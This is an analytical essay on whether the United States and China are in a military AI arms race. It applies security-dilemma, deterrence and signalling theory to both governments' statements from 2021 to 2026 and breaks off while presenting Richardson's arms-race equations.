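# Avoiding an AI arms race between the United States and China: deterrence and the security dilemma

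## What do "arms race", "security dilemma" and "deterrence" mean?

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and each says it does so to keep the peace. According to deterrence theory, visible strength prevents war by persuading a rival not to start one. But according to the theory of the security dilemma, the same strength can frighten a rival into arming and leave both sides less safe. In an arms race, each rival builds up military power quickly because the other does.

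Both theories apply to a press briefing on 2 November 2023 at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (since 2025 the Department of War). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, unveiled a strategy for spreading AI through the US forces and said that the United States was not seeking an AI arms race with China, as Wang reported in *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition*. She also explained that the AI was meant to help commanders make faster and better decisions, which "can be decisive in deterring a fight and winning in a fight", according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). Even if Hicks was sincere, a planner in Beijing would still have to decide how to respond to AI that helps the United States win a fight.

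### What military AI covers

Military AI covers many systems rather than a single weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) describes AI as an enabling technology, which armed forces build into tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines, and into command centres and supply systems. The 2023 strategy has similarly broad aims: better knowledge of the battlefield, more adaptable planning, faster "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), more resilient logistics and more efficient administration.

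In intelligence analysis, software searches images, intercepted communications and documents for items an analyst should examine. Decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose targets or suggest courses of action to commanders. Autonomous vehicles move, and autonomous weapons find and attack targets, with little or no human control. In cyber operations, AI can serve both attack and defence. A 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee covered AI for offensive and defensive tools, threat detection and automated responses to threats.

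Much of the rest is office work. ExecutiveGov reported that Hicks's department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, including debugging software, assessing battle damage faster and summarising texts. The Department of Defense says the Joint Staff, the headquarters body that serves the most senior US officer, is also putting AI into its daily operations. The 2023 strategy covers programs that summarise documents, which alarm nobody, but also programs that may well cause alarm because they shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

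### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that because human groups live side by side with no higher authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it. Each therefore gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. Herz wrote with the atom bomb in mind but thought the dilemma was as old as history.

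Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea, defined the dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) as the problem that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a better neighbourhood without endangering anyone else, but states seldom have such options. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid a foreign coast, cut off a country's trade or isolate its colonies.

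When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked that the Royal Navy could threaten German colonies and trade in every quarrel. In a 1976 book quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, Jervis wrote that states that seek the ability to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now also attack, and too little because their frightened neighbours arm in turn.

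The theory rests on three assumptions and does not apply if the facts do not fit them. One is that no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them. Jervis illustrated the effect with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Applied to arms, each state's first preference is that both disarm, followed by being the only one armed, both being armed, and being the only one disarmed. Both states would therefore prefer to disarm together, but neither will disarm without trusting the other to do the same.

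An example with invented numbers shows how much trust that takes. Suppose each state values mutual disarmament at 4, being the only armed state at 3, mutual armament at 2 and being the only disarmed state at 1. Let *p* be the probability that the rival disarms. Disarming is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better only if *p* is above one half. Now suppose being the only disarmed state would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1. A state must then be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will disarm before it does so itself, even though it values mutual disarmament as much as before. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

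In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, each player instead likes best to exploit the other, and in a single round the rational move is to defect however trustworthy the other may be. Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis pointed out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

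The security dilemma also assumes that states are uncertain about each other's intentions. Even a government that reads its rival correctly now cannot be sure what the rival will intend later, because new leaders come to power, new opportunities arise, and no government can bind its successors. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) argues that a state cannot rule out that a peaceful rival will turn aggressive, nor credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself.

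The theory also assumes that both sides would accept the present order. Few states are wholly content with it, and most will improve their position when they can do so with little effort or risk. Jervis therefore used the word "aggressive" only for states willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand. If one of the two is aggressive in that sense, the other is right to fear it, and mutual understanding will not remove that fear.

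This assumption often gets little emphasis when the term is used today. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes four elements to Herz: a world without an authority to protect states, mutual suspicion, competitive measures for self-protection, and a loss of security for everyone. Xiao finds many of these in the competition between China and the United States over AI. Three of the four would be just as visible if one of the governments were seeking to expand. Only the self-protective purpose of the competitive measures identifies a security dilemma, and outsiders cannot observe a government's motives.

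A state's motives are hard to infer from its conduct, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis observed that if conduct revealed motive, governments would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Even archival evidence can leave motives open to dispute. Jervis cited recent scholarship suggesting that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the Western powers over West Berlin, which makes the move look offensive. But Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to stop West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, and those aims look defensive.

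Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but they cannot both be safe. For example, each might feel safe only with a larger army than the other. Two governments that each felt safe only with a lead in AI would face the same dilemma, and goodwill would not resolve it.

### Deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect a bad outcome. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* gives the two beliefs that can hold an enemy back: that the effort would probably fail, or that success would bring it too much harm. Deterrence by denial relies on the first belief, using fortifications, air defences or troops that would probably stop the attack. Deterrence by punishment relies on the second, using a threat of painful retaliation afterwards, and nuclear retaliation is the standard example.

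Scholars associate the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, treats it as a difference in the nature of deterrence. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) set out to join two ideas that writers on strategy had kept apart, discouraging an attack and coping with one that comes anyway. Denial does both, because the forces that discourage an invader would also fight him. Retaliating against the invader's cities would not recover lost ground, so a threat to punish depends more on the rival's belief that the defender would carry it out.

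Deterrence of either kind requires capability, credibility and communication. The defender must be able to do what it threatens, and the rival must believe that it would and know which step would bring the response. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) is a founding text of the field, paid particular attention to credibility and communication. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of that book, he wrote that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had sat up all night checking whether this was the right policy. But declaring war on Germany for attacking Poland was a choice, and threats of that sort are harder to make believable. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling remarked that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, though no one seemed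 to doubt that federal troops would defend California.

Military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities and leave aside its intentions. Schelling objected that deterrence is about intentions, and that the hardest part is communicating one's own. Better weapons do not by themselves make a doubtful promise believable. A threat to punish an attack also gives a rival a reason to hold back only if holding back will spare it the punishment. Deterrence therefore needs some reassurance, which means action intended to convince a rival that one will not attack if it shows restraint.

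*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, describes officers who fully understand deterrence but resist the idea that their job involves threatening anyone. People who don't see their own preparations as a threat are unlikely to expect a rival to see them that way.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways of thinking, deterrence and the spiral model. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* summarises the great danger in the deterrence view as an aggressor who believes that the defenders of the status quo lack capability or resolve. In the spiral model, the danger is that fearful states mistake each other's defensive steps for threats. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, notes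 that Jervis wrote only of "deterrence" where later readers speak of the deterrence model. The longer name is useful because it distinguishes this view from deterrence theory in general, which does not assume that the rival is an aggressor.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| How war comes about | An aggressor doubts the defender's strength or resolve | Two fearful states exaggerate each other's hostility |
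| The fatal mistake | Concessions, which the rival takes for weakness | Threats, which the rival takes for hostility |
| Prescription | Stand firm and threaten punishment | Conciliate and reassure |
| Harm if the diagnosis is wrong | Frightens a state that wanted only safety | Emboldens a state that wanted conquest |
| War that inspired it | Second World War | First World War |

The handout explains how each policy backfires. When a government punishes a frightened rival, the rival grows more belligerent. The government concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. A government that appeases an aggressor teaches it that threats bring concessions. When the government later issues a serious warning, the aggressor dismisses it, goes too far and sets off a war.

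Policymakers have made both errors. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty would prove Soviet guilt. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Moscow, since the worst that could happen was some wasted money. His argument leaves out the danger that the spiral model describes, which is that a peaceful rival will arm in response. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They had learned from 1914 to interpret apparent aggression as fear, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

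The two world wars fit their models only roughly. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought that reading Hitler correctly would have brought war earlier and on better terms, but would not have prevented it, and that governments in 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly well. Mounting hostility also does not show that the spiral model applies. Threats between the United States and Japan escalated through the 1930s up to the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Jervis thought they exposed a real conflict. In his view, Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight to stop it from succeeding.

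The choice between the models therefore depends mostly on the rival's motives. Two people who agree on how threats and concessions work will still recommend opposite policies if one thinks the rival is greedy and the other thinks it is afraid. To tell the cases apart, the MIT handout suggests asking whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares, whether it knows that it has them, whether it regards its own demands as legitimate, and whether getting what it demands would make it strong enough to demand more. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. Most of these questions concern what the rival's leaders privately believe, so asking them clarifies the problem more than it solves it.

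Better information would not end every spiral either. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself. In the type that stems from the security dilemma, he writes, a state arms "deliberately and wittingly". *The Security Dilemma Revisited* likewise calls the dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. Misunderstanding makes a spiral worse, but even if two governments understand each other perfectly today, each may still arm against what the other could become.

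Jervis judged in 1988 that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Leaders want to think well of themselves, so they miss how threatening their actions look to other states, and they notice a rival's new weapons more readily than its restraint. He stated this cautiously. Caution is warranted because scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and a state's intentions can remain unclear even after its records are opened. Even a reliable average would not show a government which kind of rival it faces. Jervis concluded that states should choose policies that will not fail disastrously if they have misjudged the rival, and that are firm enough to discourage an aggressor and reassuring enough to calm a frightened state. He added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

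## Why disclaim an AI arms race while building military AI?

A government can try to look firm to an aggressor and harmless to a frightened neighbour by building weapons while saying it doesn't want an arms race. The American and Chinese governments have both done this with military AI. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has talked openly of a race, while Beijing still says it doesn't want one.

### The American disclaimer

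Reporters paraphrased Kathleen Hicks's remark of 2 November 2023 differently. According to Wang, she said the United States did not seek an AI arms race with China. AFCEA (2023), an American association for military communications and electronics, reported her as saying that the country was not in an AI race with China at all. The difference matters because a government in a security dilemma can sincerely want no race and still be in one. The Department of Defense left the remark out of its own account of the launch.

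Hicks also told reporters that the Pentagon must "keep doing more — safely and swiftly" because of strategic competition with China (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption*, 2023). She called China "our pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which it measures its own forces. The strategy itself, Wang reported, called for stronger deterrence because China and other competitors "have widely communicated their intentions to field AI for military advantage". So Hicks denied a race and, in the same briefing, gave competition with China as a reason to build faster. Another reason was that much of the progress in machine learning was happening outside government, and she described her department's task as adopting it wherever it added military value. An armed force would probably do some of that even without a rival.

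Hicks kept to this line until she left office. In March 2024 she told a conference that the United States led because of its open society and its commitment to responsible use, and that the Pentagon had to deliver an "AI-empowered military now". Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024) described this as a lead in "the global AI arms race", but that was the reporter's phrase. In January 2025, ten days before leaving the job, she said that American "operations, activities, investments and messages" should maintain deterrence without needlessly provoking Beijing into a war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hicks Outlines Plan Tied to Strategic Competition With China*. She evidently thought that public statements were part of defence policy and that the Pentagon should plan for their effects on Beijing.

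### China's statements from 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) urged countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage", and argued that regulation would help prevent an arms race. It also called for human control over weapons, restraint in research, and no premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. But it assumed that countries would go on "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". The paper gave this advice to countries in general; it did not describe what China itself was building and made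 no commitments about it.

Two weeks before Hicks's briefing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a broader document mostly about civilian AI. The ministry called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" in its one sentence on military uses, and did not mention an arms race. It gave more space to its objections to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it presumably meant American export controls.

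China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs raised the arms race again in April 2025 in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations responding to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The submission again paired restraint with armament. It said that countries, while enhancing their "legitimate defense capabilities", should avoid seeking absolute advantage through AI, miscalculating, or undermining "the legitimate security interests of others". That last request comes close to describing the security dilemma.

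Seven months later, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, declared that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence says that China "advances its military intelligence", which here means forces equipped with AI rather than spying. It lists "global military revolution trends" among the things guiding this work, along with China's security requirements, its practical defence needs and the state of its own forces. Those trends are what other armed forces are doing, most prominently the American forces. Like Hicks, the Chinese government denied a race and counted foreign progress among its reasons to build military AI.

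On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and about reports that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesperson, answered that such choices erode accountability in war and risk "technological runaway", as reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". On 5 June, speaking about AI in general, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that it is not the preserve of major powers, "still less should it slide into competition and confrontation" (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026).

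### The American reversal

By then the Pentagon had changed its language. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth presented in a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to defence contractors. The AI strategy memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), contains the word "race" five times in six pages. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future," Hegseth wrote, "and therefore speed wins." The phrase "AI arms race" appears almost in passing, in a rule that the department should buy software whose parts it can replace at commercial speed.

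Hegseth departed most sharply from the 2023 position in the memo's passage on speed, where he wrote that officials must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a memo largely about bureaucratic obstacles it might also refer to disagreement among offices. If he meant it in the research sense, he was telling officials to accept systems that do not fully behave as intended rather than wait too long for better ones. At the 2023 launch, Hicks had instead treated safety as part of what makes a weapon useful, saying, "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems."

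He backed the language with orders. The department's digital and AI office must get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Each of the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" has one leader, who must show progress every month. A new board can waive any requirement not written into law. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

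The unclassified text of Hegseth's memo never names China. It describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector, and mentions rivals only as "adversaries" or "the enemy". Hicks had rejected the idea of a race while citing China as a reason to move quickly. Her reasons and Hegseth's overlap more than their opposing statements about a race suggest.

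Hegseth was blunter about rivals in the speech, which he gave at the SpaceX launch site in Texas. He said the United States was done with "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, was more restrained. In it, officials promised "dominance" and a "wartime approach" but did not use the word "race".

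Other cabinet members made similar statements. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (June 2026) opened with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In another clip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially", and that Washington wanted to keep its lead.

The Pentagon still told Chinese officers that it wanted peace, but it had stopped saying that it wanted to avoid an AI race. In mid-2026, a Pentagon official named Smith spoke at the Chinese embassy, at an event for the 99th anniversary of the PLA, China's armed forces. Smith told the guests that the United States sought "a decent peace" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*).

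### Five explanations

Officials who disclaim a race may mean it, because their aims are defensive. If so, one would expect them to tell every audience much the same thing, show some concern for how their own build-up looks to the other side, and give something up to back up the claim. Hicks's remark about not provoking Beijing and China's 2025 language on the security interests of others are both consistent with such concern. But neither government offered to give up an AI capability when it made these statements.

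Defensive aims also explain less than they seem to, because a frightened state can have them and still race. Governments with defensive aims do not always deny that they are racing, either. Hegseth openly called for the United States to win the race, and he justified American dominance as a way to stop any adversary from using AI to put American citizens and interests at risk.

A disclaimer might instead be meant to forestall the rival's build-up. If so, we would expect the speaker to address the rival and ask for the kind of restraint that would help the speaker most. China's statements fit this fairly well. Beijing objected to "absolute" military advantage or dominance in 2021, 2025 and 2026. If the United States leads, as Bessent said it does, a rule against absolute advantage constrains Washington more than Beijing. Hicks had a similar motive, because she spoke in 2023 of "a national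 position of strength", and a country in that position gains if others do not try to catch up. But anyone hoping to keep China calm would hardly have published, on the same day, a strategy that cited China's ambitions as grounds for stronger deterrence. Hegseth's language suggests that he saw nothing left to forestall, because he described the adversaries as already racing.

The American reversal best fits the explanation that officials were speaking to audiences other than the rival. If so, their words should change with the audience and the government in office, even if the rival and the weapons programmes stay much the same. Between November 2023 and January 2026, the United States changed administrations but kept its main rival and its aim of spreading AI through the armed forces.

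In 2023 the Pentagon wanted other countries to agree to common rules. The State Department had issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Hicks published an opinion article that June. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security called the article part of a "whole-of-government push" for international norms (CNAS, 2023). Talk of an arms race would have undermined that campaign. Hicks was still presenting her department as a world leader in ethical policies for military AI in October 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. Hegseth was trying to win over SpaceX engineers, members of Congress and his own officials, and he told anyone inclined to block the programme to "work somewhere else". Talk of a race suits that purpose because it gives officials a reason to skip steps.

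Technology companies have their own interest in talk of an arms race. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* is a timeline of how people have used the phrase to resist regulating large technology firms on competition, privacy and algorithmic accountability. Its first entry is a 2017 speech in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. Bessent's remark of June 2026 implies that this prediction had not come true, yet the administration was still talking about a race.

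Chinese officials also speak to outside audiences. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, interprets the 2021 paper as an effort to make China look like a responsible international player. Beijing delivered its main statements on military AI through UN bodies and a white paper addressed to "countries around the world", which supports that reading. China also presents itself in these texts as the advocate of developing countries' right to technology. Most of those countries will never compete with either power in military AI, so Beijing loses nothing with them by promising not to race.

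If the purpose is to shift blame, a denial should come with an accusation. The 2025 white paper clearly makes one, saying that "a certain country" seeks "absolute strategic superiority" by constantly expanding its armaments, and that this has escalated the arms race. These accusations do not name the United States, but they mention its alliances in Asia and its withdrawal from arms control agreements. Hegseth made a similar accusation without the denial, saying that adversaries were racing, so the United States had to race too. Even Hicks, in January 2025, said that if Beijing saw the Pentagon preparing for a conflict, this was because Washington feared that Beijing would start one. China's 2021 and 2023 texts fit this explanation less well, because they accuse nobody of starting an arms race. Blame is also weak evidence about motives, because a government responding to a real aggressor would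 use the same words as one looking for an excuse.

The remaining possibility is that the denials are true on a narrow definition of "arms race". A speaker relying on this should state, or at least imply, a measure by which the build-up does not count. China's 2025 white paper does so for nuclear weapons, stating that China "never has and never will" race "in terms of level of expenditure, quantity, or scale". These measures leave out quality, and the white paper's next paragraph lists improvements in early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability of missiles to get through defences. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, points out that the 2025 paper was China's first statement on nuclear policy since its rapid nuclear expansion became public. Readers who have seen the reports of that expansion will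 find even the narrow denial hard to accept. A defender could reply that the Chinese stockpile may grow quickly and still remain far smaller than the American one, so China is not racing for parity.

The white paper gives no standard for AI. It says only that China builds according to its own needs and circumstances, which any government could say about any weapon. The Pentagon's position was similar in 2023, when Craig Martell, then its chief digital and AI officer, said that its strategy did not pick out "a handful of AI-enabled warfighting capabilities that will beat our adversaries" but aimed to improve the organisation so that it could keep adopting new technology. The strategy he described is not an arms race if the term means matching a rival weapon for weapon. It could be one if the term means building quickly because the other side does, since an organisation can become faster at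 adopting AI for that reason.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same statement. A Chinese drafter may believe that the PLA is purely defensive, hope that Washington slows down, want credit in the UN, and blame the Americans for the trouble. An appeal to different audiences has the most support as an explanation for the American change of 2026, because it explains why the wording changed when China had not. Blame and a loose definition explain most of the white paper's disclaimer. Public statements cannot settle whether either government's aims are defensive.

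### Why the words move a rival so little

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and isn't bound by. It can still help when both sides gain from being understood, as when two drivers signal which way they will turn. A disclaimer of an arms race is harder to believe, because a state with aggressive plans would also like its rival to relax and so has reason to issue the same disclaimer as a peaceful state.

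A disclaimer should reassure a rival only to the extent that an aggressive state would be less likely than a peaceful one to make it. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing sees a 40 per cent chance that Washington has aggressive aims, and that a peaceful Washington would disclaim a race 90 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 80 per cent of the time. On hearing a disclaimer, Beijing should lower its estimate only to 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 37 per cent. If an aggressive Washington would disclaim a race only 15 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 10 per cent.

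In the disarmament example with a catastrophic penalty for misplaced trust, a state needed to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival would disarm. Even if every peaceful rival disarmed, the ordinary disclaimer would leave Beijing only 63 per cent sure, while the disclaimer that aggressors avoid would leave it 90 per cent sure, which is just enough. Governments that want to be believed therefore seek costly signals, which are acts that a state with aggressive aims would have to give up too much to fake.

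A state with no aggressive aims can also gain from a false disclaimer. In the Stag Hunt, a state that arms out of fear is still better off if the other disarms, so it benefits if the other believes it will not arm. A frightened government's disclaimer is therefore no more reliable than an aggressor's, and Beijing would have to doubt it even if it were sure that Washington had no wish to expand.

A rival can learn more when a state drops its disclaimer than when it makes one. With the first set of numbers, silence from Washington would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that US aims are aggressive from 40 to about 57 per cent, because peaceful states are less likely to stay silent than aggressive ones. If most governments routinely deny racing, Beijing learns little from another denial but more from an official memo that embraces the "AI arms race". A careful analyst in Beijing would allow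 for the likelihood that Hegseth was trying to frighten his own bureaucracy, but would still have slightly less reason to feel reassured.

Officials also tend to believe a rival's threatening words more readily than its peaceful ones. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy cited the stated intentions of China and others to field AI for military advantage as a reason to strengthen deterrence. As far as the published accounts show, China's 2021 call for restraint had no comparable influence on the strategy. This tendency is partly reasonable, because a government that announces military ambitions risks alarming its neighbours and so is less likely to do so insincerely, whereas peaceful words carry no such risk. But officials who discount peaceful words will misjudge a rival that really is peaceful and has only words to offer.

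The Chinese white paper takes the opposite view of the value of declared intentions. On nuclear weapons, it states that in present conditions "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and it counts China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical transparency of all. A smaller nuclear power has a reason to prefer declaring its intentions to publishing figures, because uncertainty about the size and location of its forces helps to protect them. But a doubtful rival cannot check a declared intention. That seems to be why the white paper also cites actions, claiming that China had conducted the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state and had closed weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai. Its passage on AI cites no comparable action to support the denial.

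### Words as a standard

The usual reply is that governments are penalized for breaking public promises. Opponents at home, allies and other states can quote the promise back, and the government suffers embarrassment and loses trust. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs. If they are heavy enough, a state that expects to race will be more reluctant to deny it, so a denial becomes some evidence of the state's intentions. On this view, China's "does not and will not" statement is useful because a diplomat can cite it the next time the PLA shows off an autonomous weapon.

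How well a denial works depends on whether anyone can tell that the government has broken its word. China's denial that it is in a nuclear arms race is narrow, but it specifies expenditure, quantity and scale, so outsiders with good estimates can test it and argue about the result. Its denial about AI is harder to test, because Beijing could describe almost anything outsiders discovered as modernisation suited to its needs. Other parts of the Chinese statements are somewhat more exact, such as the foreign ministry's 2021 request that people always be able to suspend a weapon system under their control. A Chinese weapon that no one could suspend would contradict that request.

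The penalty also depends on who can impose it. In Washington, Congress and the press can embarrass a secretary who breaks a promise. Chinese leaders face no opposition party or independent press, so any penalty would come mostly from abroad, from the UN members whose support they seek. Jiang criticised the Pentagon in March 2026 over human control of weapons, a standard Beijing has endorsed since 2021. Other governments can therefore ask the PLA to meet it too.

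The American record since 2023 gives little reason to hope that disclaimers will bind. Hicks spoke for one administration, and nothing obliged the next to repeat her words. Her promises of responsible use had firmer support than her remark about an arms race, because the Pentagon had matching written policies, including a directive on autonomous weapons updated in January 2023. But a department can rewrite its own guidance, and Hegseth's memo redefined "responsible AI" and ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He left the law, which is harder to change, in place. The contracts he demanded were for "any lawful use," and his new board could waive only rules that Congress had not enacted.

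Hegseth's call to race, by contrast, set a standard that was hard for his staff to ignore. It came with named project leaders, a 30-day target for deploying new models and monthly reports on speed to the deputy secretary. Neither government requires monthly reports on whether it is avoiding an arms race.

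## Is the military AI competition an arms race?

The United States and China have both talked about an AI arms race without saying how fast a country would have to build to be in one. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) takes as a standard the definition in a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by competition between them rather than by separate domestic forces. He applied the term only to states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. He considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, whereas growth in an arms race exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 20 or 25 per cent.

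Other scholars use different thresholds or none at all, but most look for growth well above normal. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War. A state that only modernises its forces is not in an arms race by this definition, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

### Scharre's case against the term

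Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, granted in 2021 that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but he thought military AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of more than $700 billion. Scharre also objected to treating AI as a weapon. He compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which countries use across their whole economies. Private investment in AI is far larger than military investment, but most of it does not go into weapons.

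Military AI spending could grow quickly even while it remains a small share of the budget. If the Pentagon had tripled its spending on AI research in one year, from $5 billion to $15 billion, its total spending would have risen by less than 1.5 per cent, and Wallace's test would not have detected the increase. Historians speak of an Anglo-German naval race because they can count battleships, a single category of arms. A test for a race in AI alone would need something similar to count.

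Most scholars agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tended to take this view, mainly because AI has so many uses. Hatz added that they also accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

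Scharre said again in October 2025, in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, that the military AI competition was "clearly not an arms race". He said AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, too little in his view to count even as a priority, and called the contest an "adoption competition". He argued that if the US military is five or ten years behind the best commercial AI, it gains nothing from the six- to twelve-month lead that American laboratories might have over Chinese ones.

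By June 2026, Scharre was more worried about who would win. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he wrote that the United States could no longer count on an advantage in drones or AI. He referred to the "supposed 'AI race'" and described the real position as "essentially technological parity". He expected the advantage to go to whichever armed force learned to use the technology first. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States after giving naval aviation to the Royal Air Force. He thought the United States could hope for, at best, a small lead in "a constant race".

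Scharre therefore accepts that there is a race to adopt AI but denies that there is an arms race in the sense of runaway military spending. He last denied this six months before the Pentagon published its fiscal 2027 budget request, which weakens the part of his argument that relies on spending being small.

### Richardson's equations

Wallace's last condition, that each side's growth must come from the other's, is the hardest to check. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a pair of equations that help to show why. Let *x* be one country's level of arms and *y* its rival's:

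d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The terms *ky* and *lx* are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* are the restraining effect of cost, which grows with the size of the force. Richardson thought of *g* and *h* as grievances, but they can stand for anything that makes a country arm regardless of what its rival has, including new commercial technology, lessons from other countries' wars and domestic political demands.

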